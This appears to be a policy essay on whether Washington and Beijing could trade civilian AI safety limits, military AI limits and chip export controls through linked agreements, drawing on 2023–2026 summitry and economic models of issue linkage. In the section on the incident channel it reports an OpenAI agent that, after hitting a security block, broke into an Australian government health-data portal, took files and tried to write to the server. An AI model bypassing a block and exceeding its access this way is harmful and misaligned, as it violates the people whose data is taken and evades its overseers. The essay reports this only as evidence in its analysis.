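# Could the United States and China trade civilian and military AI restraints through linked agreements?

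## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what linking would mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their presidents have discussed its dangers at five meetings since November 2023. Those meetings produced an agreement to hold government talks on AI, a shared statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and a plan for a line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In November 2026 they also produced an understanding about AI in major military operations, which the two governments describe differently. None of these depends on another, and neither government has accepted a limit on one kind of AI in return for a concession on another.

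In one possible military-civilian swap, Beijing would order its AI companies to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing them. In return, Washington would commit its armed forces to leave the launch of any major operation to a human commander. Each government would accept a limit it might otherwise have refused, because it values the other's limit more. In a chips-for-safety deal, Washington would instead let Chinese companies buy better AI chips, and Beijing would accept the same testing rule in return.

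Both bargains are cases of issue linkage, which makes agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, give an example from military diplomacy. Beijing habitually cuts off contacts between the two militaries to show displeasure at American actions elsewhere, and later offers to resume them as a concession to trade for other political aims.

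A civilian restraint is a limit or safeguard on building, testing or releasing AI models outside the armed forces, such as the testing rule above. A military restraint is a limit on how armed forces use AI, such as the rule that a human must decide on major operations. The two are hard to separate because most AI technology has both civilian and military uses. A chatbot that drafts office reports can also draft intelligence reports.

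Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. The ones that matter most here cover AI chips and the machines that make them. The most advanced chip China can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Civilian restraints on these models have to take effect before release, because a developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them.

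### Government talks and the Lima statement, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to open government-to-government talks on AI, but they did not settle the form or content of the talks. Huang and colleagues noted that the two governments described the agreement differently. The White House reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through the talks. The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI among several fields for cooperation, next to counter-narcotics. The leaders also agreed to resume defense policy talks, consultations on safety at sea and telephone links between operational commanders, all suspended since August 2022. They handled AI and military communication as separate items, and the two have remained separate since.

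The two countries held AI talks once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, without result. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. They did this in parallel statements and signed no text. The White House published both points at the time, and China's state broadcaster still listed them in October 2026 in *中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026), a chronology of the two countries' dealings on AI.

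The two governments' accounts of the Lima statement agree more closely than their accounts of any other military restraint. The statement covers only one decision, which neither government had proposed to hand to a machine, and it includes no definition of human control and no way to check compliance. Each side therefore gave up little by agreeing to it, which may explain why neither asked for anything in return.

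### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, where he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. A Chinese broadcaster later described this as an intention in principle, and in July officials had still not set a date, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum published at Stanford University, specialists saw uncertain promise in the new channels. The visit also gave the wider relationship a label, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the White House called for in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and both governments have used since.

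*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, retells a near miss at sea that CNN reported on September 18. By its account, in the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, which led to a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report, judged it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman claimed no knowledge of the matter.

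Two days after CNN's report, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Neither government has linked the meeting to the report. The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence: the delegations "also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

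Xi came to the White House on September 24, and two days later both governments published what they had agreed. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's name for AI in general; he dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. The fact sheet listed agreement on the new term among the results of the summit, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But China's State Council published nearly identical sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints beside the American ones.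 The dialogue therefore covers ordinary AI, not only future systems more capable than people.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page readout also included an agreement to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides extended their trade truce, first agreed in October 2025, by two months.

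In September, Trump was more reluctant than Xi to accept civilian AI restraints. Xi told him that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Any swap in which Washington seeks safeguards from Beijing has to account for Trump's reluctance, since Beijing could ask for the same safeguards in the United States.

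### The incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Press reports compared it to the "red telephone", the popular name for the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The published texts do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. According to a commentary on 虎嗅网, the hard question is who decides that an event is a serious threat to national security. If each government sets its own threshold, the channel will carry only what the sender chooses to send. The commentary also noted that Bessent led on the American side, while no Chinese office had publicly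 taken charge of China's side of the channel.

Two events in 2026 show how much depends on the definition. The mistaken report about the cargo ship arose inside the US armed forces, and a call to Beijing might have cleared it up but would have revealed an operation in progress. The other event was civilian. In June an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, met a security block while collecting Australian medical data. It then broke into a government health-data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. 央视新闻 reports that OpenAI noticed only in August and informed the Australian authorities on September 10. Governments cannot pass on a warning that a company has not yet given its own government, so a working channel between them would also need some civilian restraint, at least a duty on companies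 to report.

Accounts of whether the channel works also conflict. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told the Chinese broadcaster, in its October 5 report, that he understood the channel to be running. On November 10 Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it, and the Chinese report of his speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), says he hoped to build the channel with China. Bessent's office had led the negotiation, so his version deserves more weight.

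### Why chips stayed out of the talks

Greer said after the New York session that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. Greer did not suggest that Washington might ease them if China offered enough on safety, so the exclusion ruled out a chips-for-safety deal in September, whatever proposals He Lifeng brought.

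The United States and China agreed to exchange only views and warnings on AI. They could easily have arranged to trade concessions as well, because the officials who discussed AI in New York also negotiate tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths. The two governments do exchange concessions on tariffs, and are working toward lower duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Beijing did not hold up the AI dialogue over chips. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, China answered the accusation and took part in the talks anyway. The commentary concluded that the accident line deals with collisions but not with the race. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where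 Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen and spoke of cooperating on AI risks. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but in both the AI talks continued despite a new dispute over technology.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne reported both versions.

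The wider version covers every military decision that a machine makes, including those of air defense systems that fire on incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The narrower version covers only the start of a major operation, which armies already leave to commanders. "Involved" is also a loose word, because an officer who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds is involved in it. Neither version would have prevented the cargo ship episode, in which people ordered the boarding based on a false report. Both versions still go beyond Lima, since they extend to conventional operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

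The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is probably not the Shenzhen understanding in broader words, since Xi had used almost the same phrase in Washington in September, before that understanding existed. On the published record, the understanding rests on Bessent's description, and Beijing has not confirmed it in its own words. The Lima commitment is firmer because both governments put it on record.

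It is also unclear whether the new dialogue met in November or whether anyone has signed the military crisis memorandum. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A regular exchange of that kind would be the closest the two governments have come to working together on civilian restraint. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange on testing, or a signature on the memorandum.

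Xinhua reported agreement to draw up an action plan for the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could cover AI safety, military communication and technology trade in one document. But in Xinhua's account, Xi discussed trade, narcotics, AI and Taiwan in turn and set no terms linking AI to the others. Bessent separated the issues more explicitly, saying that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on human involvement in military operations, that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that the "proper chip restrictions" would be in place. The same two leaders, and often the same ministers, therefore deal with civilian safety, military AI and chips, but neither side has formally offered to exchange one for another.

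Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved when the Shenzhen meeting ended (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Decisions on the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, await that meeting.

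## How trading across issues can help or hurt a negotiation

Economists and political scientists have studied when keeping issues separate improves the chances of agreement and when it reduces them. Washington and Beijing have so far kept issues separate on AI. Most of the models deal with tariffs, pollution or competing firms, so they are useful for identifying conditions to check in the AI case, not for forecasting the outcome.

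### Why a package can succeed where separate deals fail

Suppose two states, A and B, can each veto either of two possible accords. A military accord would leave A worse off by 2 and B better off by 5. A civilian accord would leave A better off by 4 and B worse off by 1. These illustrative numbers measure how each government rates an accord compared with having no agreement.

| Deal | State A | State B | Result |
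|---|---|---|---|
| Military accord alone | −2 | +5 | A vetoes it |
| Civilian accord alone | +4 | −1 | B vetoes it |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | Both accept |

Each accord would produce a net gain for the two sides combined, but neither can pass alone because it would leave one side worse off. If the two are linked, both sides gain overall: A loses 2 from the first accord and gains 4 from the second, while B gains 5 from the first and loses 1 from the second.

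A cash payment could also make the military accord acceptable to both sides. If B paid A 3 units for it, A would have a net gain of 1 and B a net gain of 2, and they would not need the civilian accord to reach a deal. But governments rarely pay each other this way, as Conconi (2018) points out in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, so a concession on another issue has to take the place of money. Her survey starts from an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that parties who are free to trade anything can always reach an efficient deal.

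The package works only because each state loses on a different accord. If A lost 2 on the military accord and 1 on the civilian one, linking them would leave it worse off by 3.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, based this case for linkage on the economic theory of exchange. They offered it as an additional rationale because in most of the well-known linkages of their time, a state with a dominant position on one issue was trying to extend its power to others. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, argues that such lopsided linkage matters more than the mutually beneficial kind. His main example is Richard Nixon, who won limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then occupied. Both kinds can produce an agreement, but a government that signed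 under pressure has more reason to look for a way out of it.

If the military accord left A worse off by 5 instead of 2, the package would leave A worse off by 1 and B better off by 4, so A would refuse. The two accords would still produce a joint gain of 3, and adding a third item could make the package acceptable to both if A gains more than 1 from it and B loses less than 4. For example, a concession from which A gains 2 and B loses 2 would leave A ahead by 1 and B ahead by 2.

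It matters which side provides the third item. If Washington accepted military restraint in return for Chinese testing of civilian models, it would be in A's position, and the extra concession would have to come from Beijing, perhaps a promise about rare earths. Easing American chip controls would make this deal harder to reach, because it would give still more to Beijing, which already gains.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create or widen the range of deals that both sides would accept, but can also narrow or destroy it. The original package was worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If B insisted on adding an item worth 1 to B and −3 to A, A would lose 1 overall and refuse a deal that both states wanted before. A Chinese demand for better chips could have this effect if Washington thought that supplying them would harm it more than the rest of the deal would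 benefit it. Dropping the demand would make the deal acceptable to both again, and Sebenius treats removing issues as a negotiating move in its own right.

Real negotiators cannot see each other's numbers. A government whose true loss is 2 has a reason to claim 5, because doing so may win it a third item. If the other side refuses to give it that item, the talks can fail even though the original package would have suited both. Sebenius lists the need for information among the things that can upset his analysis, and the problem is probably worse for military AI, where each side hides what its systems can do.

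The order of the talks also affects who gains. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. A country whose export industries pollute heavily prefers to settle free trade first. Free trade will lead it to pollute more, so its refusal to cut pollution will do more harm to everyone else, and it can ask for more in the environmental talks. Its partner prefers to negotiate both together. The same could happen with chips. If Washington eased its export controls before raising AI safety, Chinese companies would already be training stronger models, and Beijing could demand more for restraining them.

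### Negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage

Negotiation linkage settles two or more issues in one bargain so that gains on one make up for losses on another. The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), did this on a large scale. Governments had to accept most of the resulting agreements as a package, so a country that wanted lower tariffs also took on rules about intellectual property and investment.

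Conconi's survey uses the economist Giovanni Maggi's 2016 distinction between negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage. In enforcement linkage, countries punish a breach on one issue by retaliating on another. For example, the WTO authorized Ecuador to suspend its intellectual property obligations toward the European Union in retaliation for the EU's banana trade policy. In an AI deal, the United States might tighten chip licenses after finding that a Chinese company had released a model without the promised tests.

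Participation linkage uses benefits or penalties on one issue to bring a state into an agreement on another. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, with non-members, so countries that stay out lose that trade. The United States would be using the same kind of linkage if it withheld chips until China joined an AI testing agreement.

Governments can link negotiations without formally linking enforcement. In an umbrella agreement, for example, they negotiate commitments in several sectors together but give each commitment its own checks and penalties.

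Participation linkage has been tested most directly in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), an experimental study of groups of countries that could make free trade conditional on contributing to a shared good such as a stable climate. How well this works depends heavily on whether the countries facing tariffs can retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus's earlier proposal for a "climate club" assumed that those countries had promised not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg do not consider such a promise credible.

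Once retaliation is possible, their model has two outcomes. Linkage may bring no advantage, because each country still does better by staying out whatever the others do. Or it may create a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. Even then, joining is the riskier choice for a country unsure what the others will do. They conclude, "At best, linkage is risky."

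Groups of players then voted on whether to link. Under one rule, a single vote forced the linked game on everyone. Under the other, the collective rule, linkage took effect only if it got enough votes to make joining worthwhile for all. Players attempted linkage more often under the single-vote rule but succeeded less often. Groups earned more under the collective rule, especially when trade was worth little compared with the shared good. The result applies only loosely to the United States and China, since neither government can outvote the other. But it suggests that a package they negotiate together would work better than a penalty one of them imposes, since each can retaliate.

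Linkage can also reduce cooperation on the issue used as the incentive. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, found that it may bring more countries into an agreement on a shared good while reducing the number that cooperate on the other issue. Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, found that linking independent issues does not necessarily leave countries better off overall. If chip sales depended on a testing agreement and Beijing still refused to join, both countries would lose the sales without gaining a testing agreement.

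### How linkage can deter cheating

No court can make a major power keep its word, so an agreement between two of them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must do better by complying than by cheating. Economists model this as a repeated game. In the model, both states benefit from an accord while it lasts, but either could gain more by secretly breaking it. Cheating brings a one-time gain, T, but the other side then stops cooperating for good, so the cheater loses the accord's yearly benefit, L, from then on.

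Governments care less about later years than about this one. With a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 80% of the same benefit today, and a benefit in two years for 64%. A loss of L every year from next year on is therefore equivalent to a loss today of 0.8L + 0.64L + 0.512L + ... = 4L. Cooperation holds if T is no more than 4L.

Under the general condition in Limão (2002), *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, an agreement holds only if the gain from cheating is no more than δ/(1−δ) times the resulting yearly loss, L. The discount factor δ combines a government's patience with the chance that the relationship will continue for another year, so a patient government can still have a low δ if it expects the other side's next leader to abandon the accord. Lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the future loss from 4L to 1.5L.

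Suppose T is 10 on both a military and a civilian accord, and L is 4 on the military accord and 2 on the civilian one.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Value of future loss | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military accord alone (L = 4) | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Civilian accord alone (L = 2) | 10 | 8 | No |
| The two accords linked | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Two linked accords, each with L = 2 | 20 | 16 | No |

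If a breach of either accord ends both, a state that decides to cheat will cheat on both, because it will lose both anyway. It would gain 20 and lose 24, so both accords hold. The military accord had 6 units of deterrence to spare, and linkage uses 2 of them to cover the shortfall in the civilian accord.

In the last row, neither accord has slack to offset the other's shortfall. Each falls short by 2 on its own, and the pair falls short by 4. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) proved the general result in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, a study of firms that collude in several markets at once, and Conconi restates it for governments. When the countries are alike, the issues are alike and the benefits of each issue don't depend on the other, linkage raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating in the same proportion, so it neither helps nor hurts cooperation. Economists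 call this the irrelevance result.

Linkage needs the issues to differ in some way, and a difference in timing can be enough. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) describes two firms that keep prices high together. In a market where they set prices every period, the arrangement holds if the discount factor, the weight they give to future profits, is at least 0.5. In a market where each period is in effect twice as long, the factor must be at least 0.707. Linking the markets lets both arrangements hold at 0.618 or above. An AI rule that inspectors could check only every second year might therefore be easier to sustain if it were tied to one they checked every year.

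### When linkage adds enforcement power

The accords in the table are all-or-nothing, which makes linkage look easier than it is. In Limão's model, governments also choose how far to cooperate. On the easier issue, they usually cooperate as far as the threat of punishment allows, which leaves no spare threat to support cooperation on the harder issue.

Suppose the two states had already signed a stricter military accord, with a T of 16 and an L of 4. That accord just holds, at 16 against 16. Linking it to the weak civilian accord brings the totals to 26 against 24, so the pair fails. The states could gain the civilian accord by weakening the military one to a T of 12 and an L of 3.5, which would bring both totals to 22 and let the pair hold.

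Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement and finds that it always occurs when the linked issues are independent and one is easier to enforce than the other. The exchange can still be worthwhile. Where countries have only just managed to reach free trade, a very small tariff costs them almost nothing, yet it frees enough deterrence for a useful rise in environmental standards. But the exchange creates losers, who may block it. A linked AI agreement could likewise combine a firm rule on testing with looser wording on human control of weapons, disappointing those who cared most about the weapons.

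In some cases linkage adds deterrence instead of moving it from one accord to another. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001) shows that this happens when issues are substitutes, which in the paper means that benefits on one make benefits on the other less valuable. A state that has already gained an edge by breaking one accord then gains less from breaking the second. In the earlier example of two accords, each with a T of 10 and an L of 2, suppose that cheating on both brings 15 instead of 20. The future loss of 16 now exceeds the gain, so the linked pair holds although neither accord could hold alone. Losing two substitutes at once also hurts more than the sum of the two separate losses, which strengthens the punishment further.

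Limão finds that linkage adds enforcement power when policies are "strategic complements". This seems to contradict the previous point, but the two economists apply the word "complements" to different things. Limão means the policy instruments themselves, here a tariff and a tax on polluting production, which are complements if raising one makes raising the other more worthwhile. For example, a tariff on cars increases car production at home, which can make a tax on the resulting pollution more useful.

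Cooperation requires a low tariff and a high pollution tax, so a government cheats by raising its tariff or cutting its pollution tax. Once it has raised its tariff, it gains less from cutting its pollution tax, so cheating on both brings less than the combined gains from cheating on each alone. Spagnolo would call the two issues substitutes. Limão describes this difference between the papers as trivial. In his view, the more important difference is that Spagnolo keeps the direct payoffs from each issue separate, while tariffs and pollution taxes on the same product affect each other directly.

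Limão finds that linking trade and environmental agreements adds power only if pollution crosses borders, governments care a great deal about it, and the industries that compete with imports are politically weak.

Spagnolo calls two issues complements when cheating on both at once gains a state more than the sum of the gains from cheating on each alone. Take two accords, each with a T of 10 and an L of 3. Each holds alone, because the gain of 10 from cheating is less than the future loss of 12. If cheating on both together gains 26, more than the combined future loss of 24, a state will break both. An earlier version of the paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, said in its abstract that linkage has the opposite effect on complements, which suggests that it weakens enforcement. The 2001 version makes a narrower claim. A state can break two separate accords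 on the same day, so the temptation exists whether or not the accords are linked.

Linking the two issues does harm here only if it prevents governments from delegating them to agencies that cannot coordinate a breach of both agreements, and if the issues have about the same amount of deterrence beyond what is needed to prevent a breach. In Spagnolo's model, credible delegation needs only a law that cannot be changed without parliamentary approval. Delegation would be hard to make credible for AI, because in both countries the top leader can give orders to the civilian agencies and the armed forces.

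Civilian and military AI restraints are probably complements in Spagnolo's sense, because both govern the same dual-use technology. A state that secretly skipped safeguards on its civilian models might obtain a stronger system sooner, which would also give it more to gain from breaking the military rule. If so, linking the two restraints could shift deterrence from one to the other but probably wouldn't increase the total.

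### Complexity, delay and bargaining chips

Carraro and Marchiori note in a later version of their paper that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, warned that linkage makes negotiating harder. Each added issue brings in its own experts, ministries and lobbies, and negotiators have to weigh every proposal against all the others. Conconi adds that the difficulty grows with the number of countries, which helps explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have the advantage of involving only two parties.

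A package can also delay its easiest part. Suppose negotiators have a 50% chance of finishing each accord in any year. Each would take two years on average if signed separately, but a package that waits for both would take about two years and eight months.

A government that expects to trade concessions may also toughen its policies so that it has more to concede. Conconi describes a later model by Limão in which a large country offers lower tariffs to a small one in return for cooperation on labor or environmental standards. The large country can get more in return if its ordinary tariff is high, because the discount is then bigger. This gives it a reason to raise its tariffs on countries outside the agreement, which harms them.

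Export controls on AI chips could encourage the same behavior. For example, Washington might adopt a new control that harms the United States by 1 unit and China by 3, solely so that it could trade the control's removal for a concession. If the talks succeed, Washington gains the concession by giving up something it never needed, but if they fail, both countries are left with the harm. China could do the same by starting a military AI program that it planned to trade away. There is little sign that Washington adopted its present chip controls for this purpose, since American negotiators kept them out of the September talks.

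### How one false alarm can end two agreements

In the repeated game so far, each state knows whether the other has cheated. Suppose instead that each accord has a 10% chance every year of a false alarm, an innocent event that looks like a breach and ends cooperation. Two separate accords each last 10 years on average. If they are linked so that an alarm on either one ends both, the yearly chance of collapse is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the pair lasts about 5.3 years on average. Each separate accord has a 59% chance of surviving five years, and the chance that at least one of them does is 83%. The linked pair has a 35% chance of surviving that long.

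Thomas uses a similar example for firms, with a one-in-four chance of a bad shock in each of two markets. The chance that cooperation survives in both is 9 in 16, whether or not the firms link the markets. In separate markets, cooperation also has a 6-in-16 chance of surviving in just one. Linkage eliminates that possibility because a bad shock in either market ends cooperation in both, so the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 16 to 7 in 16.

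False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects an accord to collapse anyway loses less by breaking it. With a 10% alarm rate, the future loss from breaking the military accord alone, with its L of 4, falls from 16 to about 10.3, still just more than the gain of 10. For the linked pair, it falls from 24 to about 11, far below the gain of 20. The military accord alone can withstand a yearly alarm rate of up to 10.7%, while the pair fails at just under 2%. Linkage that works in theory may therefore need much better verification (the means of finding out whether the other party is keeping its commitments) than its strongest accord would need alone.

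Thomas calls the all-or-nothing rule too simple and considers a softer one, in which firms react mildly when only one market looks suspicious and harshly when both do. A single false alarm then does limited damage. But when shocks are rare, a firm can cheat in one market, count on the other to look normal, and blame bad luck. Thomas finds that linkage brings no benefit in that case. It may also bring none when one market is fully visible and the other is not, and frequent shocks in the unclear market can destabilize the visible one. A rule on testing public AI models is closer to the visible market, and a rule on the use of AI in military command is closer to the unclear one.

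These figures assume that false alarms on the two accords are unrelated. But a single incident could raise suspicion on both at once, for instance if an AI agent from a civilian company broke into a military network. Separate accords would then also tend to collapse together, and linking them would do less harm than the 19% figure implies. The trigger can also come from outside both accords. *Linkage Politics*, an article on repeated games, shows how a breakdown of cooperation in domestic politics can bring down an international agreement when punishments connect the two.

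Separate penalties do not fully protect a swap from contagion. In the opening example, A accepts a loss of 2 on the military accord only because the civilian accord brings it 4. If the civilian accord collapses, A still bears the loss and will want to leave the military accord, even if the text gives it no right to. Separate penalties protect best when each accord would be worth keeping by itself, but then the two states did not need a package to agree on them.

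## The case for a package deal

Some writers think the chip controls are worth more as part of a bargain than as a permanent barrier. They argue that the controls hurt China a lot but protect the United States only a little, so Washington should be willing to trade some of them for Chinese limits on dangerous AI. A package can succeed where separate deals fail when a concession matters more to the side receiving it than to the side making it.

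Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took up this argument in the spring of 2026. He had supported the controls in a 2023 essay, but after a book tour in China he argued in the New York Times that they had failed and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons.

### Mallaby's proposal

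Mallaby distinguishes the danger of a war between the United States and China in which both use AI from the danger that criminals, terrorists or rogue states get hold of a powerful model. With nuclear weapons, he argues, deterrence contained the first danger and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contained the second. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections and did not build a bomb. He thinks Washington has concentrated on staying ahead of China and neglected proliferation.

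Mallaby worries about a Chinese open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed the White House in April 2026. When attackers used Claude and ChatGPT against Mexican targets, Anthropic and OpenAI shut off their access, which no company could do if the attackers had downloaded the model. Mallaby estimated that China was about eight months behind the American frontier, and said that even a 15-month lag would not change his argument. Counting from April 2026, those lags put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos between December 2026 and July 2027.

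He described the terms in a May 2026 interview with The Wire China. Both governments would review advanced models before release and control how companies release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither would allow open-weight release of powerful models. Other countries would have to go along, because none has its own full supply of chips and models. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, an episode of his Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said these countries should get help in obtaining AI if they accepted the same rule. Countries with a responsible AI safety institute could also have their own "kill switch", the power to cut off a model's users, so they would not depend on an unpredictable White House.

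The nuclear analogy therefore describes a bargain between the two AI powers and everyone else. Access to chips is a separate incentive for China to co-sponsor it. Mallaby called it a "sweetener" and said that "removing or loosening" the chip controls would be a trade worth considering, though he would keep them while talks began and would not give them up unilaterally. By late June, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he spoke of trading only "a little bit" of the restriction for a joint agreement against proliferation.

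Mallaby argues that Washington has reason to offer China concessions even though China has its own reasons to keep hacking tools away from criminals. Beijing might restrict a Mythos-type model at home to protect its own networks and still let open-weight versions go abroad, where they would mostly disrupt Western systems. On this reasoning, Washington should use its concessions to secure limits on what Chinese companies release to the rest of the world, rather than limits that Beijing would impose anyway.

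Mallaby argues that the controls have failed. Chinese companies kept producing strong models after 2022. Smugglers brought in chips, and Chinese companies could legally rent American ones through cloud services. He also rejects what he calls the "singularity delusion", the belief that the first laboratory to build AI that improves itself will win for good. He argues that companies and armies take a long time to put a model to work, so a lead of a few months matters less than speed of adoption. The controls also make it harder to get China's help against proliferation, because they are meant to hold back its industry.

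These reasons are not equally strong. The Commerce Department narrowed the cloud loophole in November, after he made the argument. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, expects them to have more effect as training requires more chips. He estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce at most about 4% of Nvidia's AI computing power in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that controls alone will not stop China but doubts that they are the right thing to trade. Beijing kept talking about AI after the new chip rule in November, so the controls have not prevented dialogue. They may still prevent a binding limit, which would require Beijing to give up much more than talking does.

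Mallaby admits that his evidence of Chinese interest is thin. He spent eight days in China and had about 30 conversations, mostly with academics and technology companies, and found that people raised AI safety before he did. One chief executive was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open-weight. But the translator of Mallaby's book warned him that this was an elite conversation and that the Communist Party had little will to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby claims only that a deal is worth trying for, and said he was "not at all certain that we would get the deal".

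### Trade talks, pacing and shared computing power

In 2025, just after Washington and Beijing cut their tariffs on each other, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that if the two could make a deal on trade, they could also sign a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of national AI safety institutes that included China would judge whether a model was safe, and governments would enforce those judgments by controlling computing power.

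In return for safety, the article proposes a concession on chips rather than lower tariffs. Controls on computing power would apply to both countries "on equal terms" and replace the ones Washington now imposes on China. Beijing might value this more than a larger quota of Nvidia chips. It would also require more of Washington, which would have to accept limits on its own companies' computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes further, with the two countries leading a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training.

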